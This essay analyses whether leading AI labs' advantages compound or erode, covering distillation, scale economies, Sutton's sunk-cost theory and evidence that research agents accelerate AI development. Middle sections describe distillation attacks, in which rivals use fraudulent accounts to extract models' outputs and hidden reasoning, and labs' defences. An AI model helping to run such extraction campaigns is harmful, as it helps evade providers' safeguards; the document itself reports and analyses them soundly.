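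Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. One study it cites found that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 or 3 percent. That benefit is useful but far less than tenfold, though market value is only a rough guide to research efficiency. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy everything important.

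Copying can keep a follower's lag from growing but can't eliminate it, because even a follower that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months. A lab that only copies will therefore stay at least one training run behind, plus however long the leader used its model privately before releasing it.

### Training on a rival's outputs

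The third channel is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to imitate the responses. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for labs with little compute to keep up.

DeepSeek's use of its R1 model to train smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family gives an idea of how much can be transferred from one model to another. The training data contained about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The scores below are for competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The second column counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token.

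| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter version comes close to its teacher on all three tests. The smallest version still does well on MATH, but it loses almost two-thirds of the teacher's AIME score and, on GPQA, keeps very little of the teacher's margin over the 25 percent that guessing among four answers would give. The estimated compute savings from distillation, compared with ordinary training, also vary widely, from several-fold for a given GPQA score to multiple orders of magnitude for a given MATH score. A follower that cares about one narrow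 skill can save a great deal of compute, but this doesn't mean it can copy a whole frontier model with similar savings.

Distillation appears to yield smaller savings when models are judged on broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Even so, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. Mini models do worse on some other measures, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

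Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but not close it. A trailing lab would still have to do much of the reinforcement learning itself, because models typically need their own practice to reason well in varied settings.

### How much distillation has helped followers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

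Anthropic says that these labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company supports limits on chip exports to China, and this claim helps it argue that Chinese progress does not show that the limits have failed. The volume of exchanges supports the claim unevenly. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens, assuming a round 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, and could plausibly have made a real difference.

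On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, less than half what DeepSeek used for its small Qwen models. So little data seems unlikely to account for much of DeepSeek's progress. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and those grades may be more useful per token. It could have drawn on other companies' models too.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. OpenAI linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’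 encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Rivals clearly think this data is worth a lot of effort, but the amount they collect is a poor guide to how much their models improve.

An experiment in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) comes closer to measuring the benefit. OpenAI trained two "student" copies of one pretrained model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the stronger model's exact reasoning. The other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including final answers and summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most compute tested. With less compute, the other student did better.

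OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting a model's reasoning can limit how far hacking skills spread. The results also suggest that followers can learn a lot from ordinary visible answers, which a lab can't hide from paying customers. But both students learned from the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much better distillation is than no distillation.

### How leaders defend themselves

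Labs have recently become much better at blocking distillation, at least by their own measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reports that in its tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

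If followers collect 99 percent less data, what they learn may fall by less than that. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises researchers for testing defences against followers that only distil, when a capable follower would probably do reinforcement learning afterwards. With that extra step, answers and summaries of the reasoning were enough to copy reasoning abilities. This is consistent with OpenAI's experiment, in which further training removed much of the advantage of seeing the exact reasoning.

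A lab can also punish copying, but only if it can detect it. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) presents an economic model of one established firm and one competitor that distils the firm's model. In the model, when detection is possible, a competitor that distils more is more likely to be caught. When detection is unreliable, the established firm can respond by distilling its own model, which limits the harm to the firm while keeping some competition, to the benefit of users. Leading labs have full access to their own models' reasoning, and they routinely distil those models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

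The surest defence is to keep the best model private, since nobody can train on the outputs of a model they can't use. The lab could still use the model as a research agent, which is one of the main benefits of a lead. Or it could offer the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use two months later.

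However, a leading lab that keeps a model private loses sales, which pay for much of its compute. Withholding also works badly when two labs are close together, because if one withholds its best model and the other releases an equally good one, followers can distil the released model. The first lab then loses customers without protecting its lead. This defence is therefore most useful to a lab that already has a comfortable lead, or to several leading labs that all hold back.

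Secrecy about methods costs less but gives weaker protection. Other labs followed o1 quickly, which shows how much they can work out from a product and a few public details, and departing staff take knowledge with them. Secrecy can still help the leader learn more from others than they learn from it, because a lab that publishes little can go on reading what academics and open-model developers publish and using whatever works.

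### When copying narrows the gap

The case for erosion therefore depends on diffusion helping followers more than it helps the leader. One way to see this is to adjust the gap in compute for how efficiently each lab uses it:

effective gap = compute gap × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute. If a new method spreads to both labs and makes their compute four times as productive, the effective gap is still ten times. If distillation gives the follower a fourfold gain and the leader nothing, the gap falls to 2.5 times. If the leader meanwhile doubles its own efficiency (for example, by adopting the follower's published ideas), the gap is five times. To catch up, the follower would need a gain ten times as large as the leader's.

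The follower would also have to keep getting such gains. If the fourfold saving happens only once and the leader's advantage in compute then grows from tenfold to twentyfold, the effective gap rises from 2.5-fold to fivefold. A lead keeps eroding only if each new generation of models gives followers something new to copy that is worth more than what the leader gains from being ahead.

When labs have similar compute, a much smaller difference in efficiency gains is enough for the follower to catch up. A lab with two-thirds of the leader's compute needs a gain only one and a half times as large as the leader's. But such labs have less to learn from each other, and each is probably ahead in something, so ideas are likely to flow both ways. The argument that leads erode is most convincing for rivals that can afford to train a frontier model as soon as they know how, and much less convincing for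 labs that have the knowledge but only a tenth of the compute.

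## The case that ordinary scale economies explain concentration

Even a lab that knows exactly how to build a frontier model has to pay to train it. People who attribute concentration to ordinary scale economies think this cost is enough to explain why so few labs compete at the frontier, even if being ahead doesn't help a lab extend its lead.

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on training, however many people use its models, and $2 on serving each unit of use. If it sells Q billion units a year, then in dollars

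average cost = 2 + 10/Q

A lab that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $3, and one that sells 5 billion has an average cost of $4. If the smaller lab doubles its sales, its average cost also falls to $3, because average cost in this example depends on how much a lab sells now, not on how much it sold before.

Doubling sales may be hard, though. At a price of $3.50, the larger lab makes a profit, while the smaller one loses 50 cents a unit, or $2.5 billion a year. The smaller lab needs investors or a rich parent company to cover the losses while it grows. If investors will back any lab with a credible plan, a newcomer can fund its growth to the same size, but if they back only the leader, economies of scale become part of a feedback loop.

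The $10 billion is at the high end for a single training run. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million, and that a run might cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The paper also cites an academic estimate that costs were growing 2.4-fold a year, which would put a run at about $1 billion by the end of 2026.

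### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could. In the example, one lab could supply 10 billion units for $30 billion. Two labs splitting the market evenly would together spend $40 billion, because each would train its own model.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly for this reason. They noted that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, but that it would also have a lot of market power. A developer can also spread the training cost of a general-purpose model over many industries. Scarce chips, data and skilled researchers make entry harder still for newcomers. Vipra and Korinek expected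 very few leaders, with intense competition behind the frontier.

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), reports that 16 labs had since produced better models than the original GPT-4. On a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, OpenAI's top model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's in a given comparison. Many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers.

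Elon Musk's lab xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. xAI's rise is also evidence that leads did not compound strongly in those years, since the lab started without one. Staying near the top may be harder. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs, but includes xAI only with a "maybe".

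Korinek and Vipra still think the market could become much more concentrated. Rising training costs reduce the number of labs the market can support, while market growth increases it. Suppose all the labs together earn $60 billion a year after paying to run their models. If each spends $10 billion a year on training, the market can support six labs. If training costs double and earnings stay the same, it can support three.

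Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. So far, the market, or investors' hopes for it, seems to have kept up with costs. An OECD report describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" because entry is expensive. But it also finds that the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers typically stay in that group for only a few months.

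Korinek and Vipra treat the loop through research agents, which they call the "intelligence feedback loop", as a separate force. They think it may let the leading lab keep widening its lead, as long as progress doesn't get harder too quickly. Their 2023 paper also treated self-improving models separately, as a development that could change the market's dynamics. Their argument from costs doesn't need this loop, so evidence of high costs and few labs can't show that the loop exists. Some formal work leaves the loop out; for example, *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) analyses how a monopolist should train its models to maximise profit, and explicitly ignores the possibility that better models speed up later improvements.

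### Cheap models six months later

Goldstein and Salib reject the idea that AI is a natural monopoly. They illustrate the usual theory with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If someone built a second factory, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory. So nobody has much reason to build the second one.

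They argue that spending a huge amount on training keeps an AI lab ahead only briefly, because training an equally good model six months later is cheap. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They give two reasons to expect this to continue. Each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in training compute, so a lab that accepts slightly lower performance saves a lot of money. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability.

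How much this matters depends on whether customers will accept a model six months out of date. *Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay from Silicon Continent, argues that cheap open-weight models limit what the frontier labs can charge. It compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, with MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, at $1.15. The limit seems real, but it can't be very tight if some customers pay about 22 times as much for the better model. Goldstein and Salib therefore have a stronger case against a monopoly over AI in general than against a lasting oligopoly at the frontier.

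### Why a larger market may not have room for more labs

If technology fixes the cost of entering a market, a larger market can support more firms. For example, if each lab must spend $10 billion on training and the labs' combined earnings after serving costs double from $60 billion to $120 billion, the number of labs the market can support rises from six to twelve. But labs choose how much to spend on training, and if customers pay more for better models, a larger market gives every lab a reason to spend more. If each lab now spends $20 billion, the market can still support only six.

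The economist John Sutton called such spending an *endogenous sunk cost*. It is sunk because a firm can't get the money back if it leaves the market, and endogenous because competition between firms determines its size. Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, gives computer chips as an example. Buyers care almost entirely about speed or capacity, and a manufacturer can improve both by investing in a better factory.

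Ellickson also restates Sutton's theorem about the minimum size of the largest firm. Let S be the market's total yearly sales. Suppose a firm that spends K times as much on quality as any rival can always earn at least δS before subtracting that spending. Then the largest firm's market share can't fall below δ/K.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Let F be the most that any firm now spends on quality. A newcomer could spend KF and earn at least δS. If no newcomer can profit from doing this, KF must be at least δS, so F must be at least δS/K.
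2. The firm that spends F must have sales of at least F, or it would lose money.
3. Its market share is therefore at least F/S, which is at least δ/K.

The largest lab's minimum market share does not depend on the size of the market. If a lab that outspent every rival two to one could earn 30 percent of total sales, the largest lab would have at least 15 percent of the market, whether the market was worth $100 billion or $10 trillion.

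Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, showed under stricter conditions the stronger result that the number of surviving firms can have an upper limit that doesn't depend on the size of the market. This happens when the cost of serving a customer rises so slowly with quality that everyone would choose the best product if every product were sold at cost. Competition between the best few products then pushes their prices so low that nobody would buy a worse one at a price that covers its cost.

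AI may not meet that condition. If the best models cost much more to run, many customers would prefer a weaker model sold at cost, which leaves room for small, cheap models. The large price difference between Claude and MiniMax suggests that the best models do cost much more to run, though part of the difference may be profit.

Evidence from other industries supports Sutton's broader idea. Ellickson compared supermarkets, which invest heavily in store size and selection, with small grocery stores, which compete mostly on location. The combined share of the four largest supermarket firms stayed above about 30 percent even in the largest American cities, while the minimum for grocery stores fell below 10 percent. In British manufacturing, George Symeonidis found that larger markets are usually less concentrated, but that this relationship does not hold in industries that spend heavily on research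 or advertising. Sutton's book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

AI labs seem to fit the theory well, since they compete by spending heavily upfront on better models. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei gives a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on training the next one.

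Sutton's theorem doesn't predict which firm will be the largest. Three labs could swap places every few months while the market stayed just as concentrated. The fact that the same few labs keep competing at the frontier is therefore weak evidence that any one of them has a lasting lead.

### Learning by doing

*Learning by doing* lies between plain economies of scale and cumulative advantage. A firm's costs fall as it gains experience from everything it has produced so far, so a newcomer with the same current sales still has higher costs.

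Suppose the cost of serving a unit falls by 20 percent each time a lab's total past output doubles. The leader has served 40 billion units and now pays $2 to serve each one. A newcomer that has served 10 billion is two doublings behind and pays about $3.13. If each lab sells 10 billion units a year and spends $10 billion on training, their average costs per unit are $3 and $4.13. Matching the leader's sales and training budget no longer gives the newcomer the same cost.

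However, the gap can shrink over time. If both labs sell another 10 billion units a year for three years, the leader's serving cost falls to about $1.67 and the newcomer's to $2. The difference shrinks from $1.13 to 33 cents because the newcomer's experience grows faster in percentage terms. The leader's advantage from learning by doing compounds only if its lower costs win enough extra sales to offset the newcomer's faster percentage growth in experience.

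*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), by the economists Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan, models two firms that sell different products and set prices for a series of buyers. Each sale lowers the seller's future costs until it has nothing more to learn. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader more likely to win the next sale if firms care either very little or very much about future profits. If they care a moderate amount, a longer lead may not have this effect, because a follower may cut its price sharply to gain experience.

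For labs, the effect depends on how much experience carries over from one model to the next. Knowing how to run a large fleet of chips efficiently probably remains useful for years, but tricks for serving a particular model may be worthless once the lab replaces it, so each new generation could reduce the newcomer's disadvantage.

### The comparison with cloud computing

Amodei told Patel that he expects AI to resemble cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" companies. He contrasts this with social media, which can produce a monopoly because people want to be on the network that everyone else uses. Cloud computing has few companies, he says, because entry takes a great deal of money and expertise. Someone who put up $100 billion would also be betting that a new company could do everything the existing ones have learned to do. Even if it succeeded, its entry would reduce profit margins.

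He also mentions Cournot equilibrium, a standard model in which each firm chooses how much to sell given its rivals' output. With few firms, the price stays above cost. Suppose serving a unit costs $2, the labs are identical, and customers spend a total of $90 billion a year whatever the price. The model gives a price of $3 with three labs and about $2.22 with ten. With three labs, each earns $10 billion after serving costs, just enough to pay for $10 billion of training. A fourth lab would stay out because its entry would reduce earnings to $5.6 billion each, which wouldn't cover training.

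If customers spent $180 billion instead, the market could support at most four labs. Doubling the market adds only one lab, even though the training cost stays fixed, because each entrant drives down the price.

This stable outcome depends on labs not fighting an all-out price war. Amodei thinks they can avoid one because models differ in style and in what they are good at, more than cloud services do. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (2026) instead describes models as "largely undifferentiated" and switching costs as low. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that prices might also stay above cost because labs have limited capacity to serve customers. In that paper's model, better systems win larger market shares but not the whole market, because customers have different preferences.

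An oligopoly may also be temporary. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before most of the companies failed and one or a few dominated. Labs that lose money today might follow the same pattern, although Amodei told Patel that their margins on serving customers are already "very positive".

In August 2026, Amodei said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the compute it requires, but that this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He has reasons to play down the risk of monopoly, and he jokes that his lawyers never want him to use the word. His view is compatible with the compounding gains that Anthropic's prospectus describes if those gains help three or four labs at similar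 rates, or are too weak to drive the other labs out.

### How to tell the positions apart

All three positions are consistent with a market of three or four large labs. They differ on what should happen when circumstances change.

| Test | Leads compound | Leads erode | Scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower receives as much money as the leader | It still falls further behind | It catches up, and was already gaining with less money | It draws level once it has built the same capacity |
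| The leader stumbles for a year | A rival takes over and pulls away | The old leader soon catches up by copying the new one | The old leader recovers if it still has the money |
| Chips and other supplies stop being scarce | The leader loses one advantage, but its research agents may still widen the gap | Followers that already know the methods catch up sooner | More labs enter, unless all of them respond by spending more on training |
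| The lag in months over several years | It grows | It shrinks towards the time needed to copy and train a model | It stays steady if relative spending does, and is close to zero between equally funded labs |

The most direct test of whether leads compound is whether a follower catches up once it has as much money as the leader. Amodei says that data centres take a year or two to build, so a newly rich follower could remain behind for that long even if only scale matters. Investors also choose labs that they already expect to do well, so the test seldom isolates the effect of money.

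Google is the best-known example of a lab that stumbled. Its return to the frontier is hard to reconcile with strong compounding at the time, but it doesn't show whether Google caught up through scale or because its rivals' leads eroded, since it had plenty of money and could also learn from what they released. Labs with little compute provide better evidence. If they stay only a few months behind while the leaders increasingly outspend them, scale can't be the whole explanation.

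These cases don't rule out compounding in the future. Amodei told Patel that coding models had only recently begun to speed up research enough to matter, and that the resulting advantage was gradually growing. If he is right, Google and xAI caught up before the strongest of the proposed feedback loops had much effect, so cases from 2026 onwards should count for more.

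## Whether better research agents widen the gap between labs

A lab whose agents double its pace of research hasn't necessarily increased its lead, because its rivals' agents may be doing the same for them. People often treat faster research and a larger lead as one claim. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, moves directly from compounding gains to stronger leadership. There is now fairly good evidence that agents speed up research, but much less that they increase the leader's advantage over its rivals, partly because the most thorough study covered only one lab.

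### How much agents speed up research at Anthropic

That study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, and figures on what the company spent on running agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to extracts from the report quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

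METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. Scores have since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

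Anthropic had earlier put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Anyone following only the public models would therefore miss part of the acceleration.

METR estimates that agents account for about 80 percent of this speedup, but calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, although labs also use compute to run experiments and agents. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

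The shape of the curve is also disputed. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) and found that another pattern also fits well, in which scores jump once when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrive and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump could come from building a bigger model, which a rival can also do, so only the steeper slope is a sign of continuing help from agents. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

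Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In a May note about its own survey, METR (2026) had warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

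Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. If Claude took over 26 percent of the work and people spent the time saved on the rest, output would rise by about 35 percent (1 / 0.74). The measured speed-up is larger, which makes sense if most of the benefit still comes from Claude assisting people, as staff told METR it does.

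### From faster work to faster progress

A twelvefold gain in productivity may be compatible with a twofold gain in progress, because researchers also need results from experiments. An experiment that takes a week of computing still takes a week even if someone writes the code in an hour.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. That result comes from a formula in which progress rises with the speed of labour to the power 0.4, which gives 2.7 for staff who are 12 times as fast. A different model, in which half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments that agents can't shorten, gives 1.6 for staff who are four times as fast and about 1.8 for staff who are 12 times as fast. In that model, no increase in staff speed could more than double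 the rate of progress.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding took half their time, a standard formula from economics makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). Raising 2.8 to the power 0.4 to estimate the effect on progress gives a gain of only about 1.5 times. Kwa adds that much of the new code may be wordy or barely useful, which would lower the estimate further.

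Researchers at OpenAI implied an even smaller benefit when the company asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports median answers of 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If progress rises with the square root of compute, losing 30 percent of it slows a team by about 16 percent, so agents worth that sacrifice speed the team up by about 20 percent. The headcount answer implies about the same speedup if progress rises with labour to the power of 0.4. However, the researchers may have been comparing frontier agents with slightly older ones rather than with no agents at all.

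These indirect methods suggest a wide range, and a doubling at Anthropic is towards the upper end. The best evidence for a doubling may be in the unpublished parts of METR's report. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

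If McCandlish is right, Anthropic knows something about speeding up research that at least some rivals don't know but could use. Having that knowledge to itself would help Anthropic extend its lead, but the lead could shrink if those rivals found out. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, which gives it a reason to suggest that it has valuable secrets, but METR saw the material and agreed that it was informative.

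### Why a faster leader need not pull away

Suppose that a lab's pace depends only on how capable its best model already is, because better models make better research agents. In symbols,

dK/dt = v(K)

where K is capability and v(K) is the pace at that level. Both labs follow the same rule, and the follower reached its present level three months after the leader did. It now has agents as good as the leader had three months ago, so it works at the pace the leader had then and arrives at the next level three months late as well. The same is true of the level after that. The follower retraces the leader's whole path after a fixed delay, however steeply v rises.

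The capability gap still grows. In the invented figures below, each lab's rate of progress doubles every year, and the leader starts at 14 points a year on a capability index.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace (points a year) | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| Capability gap (points) | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Lag (months) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the leader always has better agents than the follower and always works faster because of them, yet its lead in time does not grow. In an earlier example, agents sped up research by 30 percent at the leader and 20 percent at the follower, which gave the leader an extra month a year, measured at the follower's present pace. If the follower's agents also provide a 30 percent speedup by the time it gets to where the leader is today, the extra month disappears.

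A constant lag can still hurt the follower. In the table, the leader's three-month lead equals a year of progress at the original pace by the end of the second year. Customers and investors may care more about that difference in progress than about the number of months, and their money could then buy the leader the extra inputs that lengthen the lag.

The argument requires the follower to have the same inputs at each *level* as the leader had there, not the same inputs on each *date*. Labs' compute grows every year, so a follower that matches the leader's compute today has more than the leader had at the follower's current level, and it advances faster from there than the leader did. If growing inputs were the only reason the pace in the table doubles, both labs would gain the same number of points each year. The gap would stay at 3.2 points, and the lag would shrink to about a month and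 a half after one year and three weeks after two.

Selling agents has a similar effect. A follower that can rent the leader's best agent gets some of the leader's speed without having caught up. The leader can prevent this by keeping its newest agent private or banning rivals from using it, but that alone only restores the fixed delay. The delay grows only if the leader had more inputs at a given level than the follower has when it reaches that level, or found methods there that the follower doesn't find.

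### How unequal compute lengthens the lag

Compute is the easiest input to quantify. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.5, and the leader always has 1.5 times as much compute as the follower. The leader's pace is 1.5^0.5, or about 1.22, times the follower's. In 12 months the leader does research that would take the follower about 14.7 months, so the follower's lag, measured at its own pace, grows by about 2.7 months a year.

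How fast the lag grows depends heavily on the exponent. The next table shows how many months the lag grows each year if nothing leaks from one lab to the other.

| Leader's compute, relative to the follower's | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 2.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 times | 9.3 | 25.9 | 108.0 |

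The bottom row, with an exponent of 0.5, can match the real world only if trailing labs copy a lot from the leaders. At that exponent, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall more than two years further behind every year. But Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models only about four months behind, and those models tend to come from Chinese labs with far less compute than the leaders.

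The model can include copying as a rate at which the lag shrinks. Hassabis's remark that open-source developers take about six months to reimplement the leading labs' ideas corresponds to a rate of roughly 1.4 a year. With 1.5 times the compute and an exponent of 0.5, the lag grows until it levels off at 2.7 / 1.4, or about 1.9 months. With ten times the compute, it levels off at about 18 months. That is still far more than four months, so probably copying is faster than this, compute matters less, or the index makes followers look better than they are.

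In all these cases, the extra compute acts like the constant c in the gap equation. The lead compounds only if being ahead helps the lab get more compute, which depends on investors and suppliers.

But agents may raise the exponent on compute. Suppose research depends equally on human labour and compute, so its pace is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of compute. If two labs have equally many researchers and the leader has 1.5 times the compute, its pace is 1.22 times the follower's. If agents replace the researchers, the leader can also run 1.5 times as many agents, so its pace becomes 1.5 times the follower's. The follower's lag then grows by 6 months a year instead of 2.7 or, once copying is included, settles at about 4.3 months instead of 1.9.

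This seems to be the best argument that research agents widen the gap between labs. It applies even if the leader's agents are no better than its rivals', as long as the leader has the compute to run more of them. It also gets stronger as agents become more autonomous, so weak effects in the past are only limited evidence against it. The exponent probably wouldn't reach 1, because a thousand agents working at once will repeat some of one another's work, and a lab also has to take compute away from customers to run them.

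Agents also help followers copy. They do best on well-specified work, and reproducing a known result is better specified than finding a new one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must replicate a published paper's results using its code and data. In 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Fifteen months later, they succeeded on nearly all of it. Copying a rival's secret method is much harder, because the follower doesn't have the code and data. Still, a follower that has heard roughly what the leader did can now set hundreds of agents to work on the details.

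### Returns to research and the compute bottleneck

Whether agents produce runaway progress is a separate dispute from whether they widen the gap between labs, although the answer to one affects the other. Runaway progress depends on *returns to research effort*, measured by r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Ideas generally get harder to find, which lowers r. But if agents do the research, each doubling of efficiency also lets a lab run twice as many of them on the same chips.

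When agents do all the work and nothing else limits it, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last (about 19 percent longer when r is 0.8), and progress slows down unless the lab adds chips or people. If r is above 1, each takes less time (about 13 percent less when r is 1.25). In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether this feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

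Even with r above 1, two labs on the same path stay the same number of months apart, but that lag covers more doublings as progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.25. After ten doublings, which take a little under six years, the next takes only three months. A follower three months behind would have started about a quarter of a doubling behind and would now be a full doubling behind.

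The main argument against expecting runaway progress is that experiments need compute, and better agents don't create chips. If experiments and labour matter equally, doubling the number of agents on a fixed stock of chips multiplies research output by only 2^0.5, an increase of about 41 percent. Returns then have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for progress to keep accelerating. If agents can't substitute for experiments at all, no level of returns is high enough. People who take this view add that the important experiments have to be big, because many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones.

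OpenAI's figures suggest that labour will also remain a bottleneck for a while, because agents are much better at some jobs than others. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35 percent that involved launching them and 25 percent that involved writing code for serving models. A project that needs all three can move only about as fast as people can do the parts that agents get wrong.

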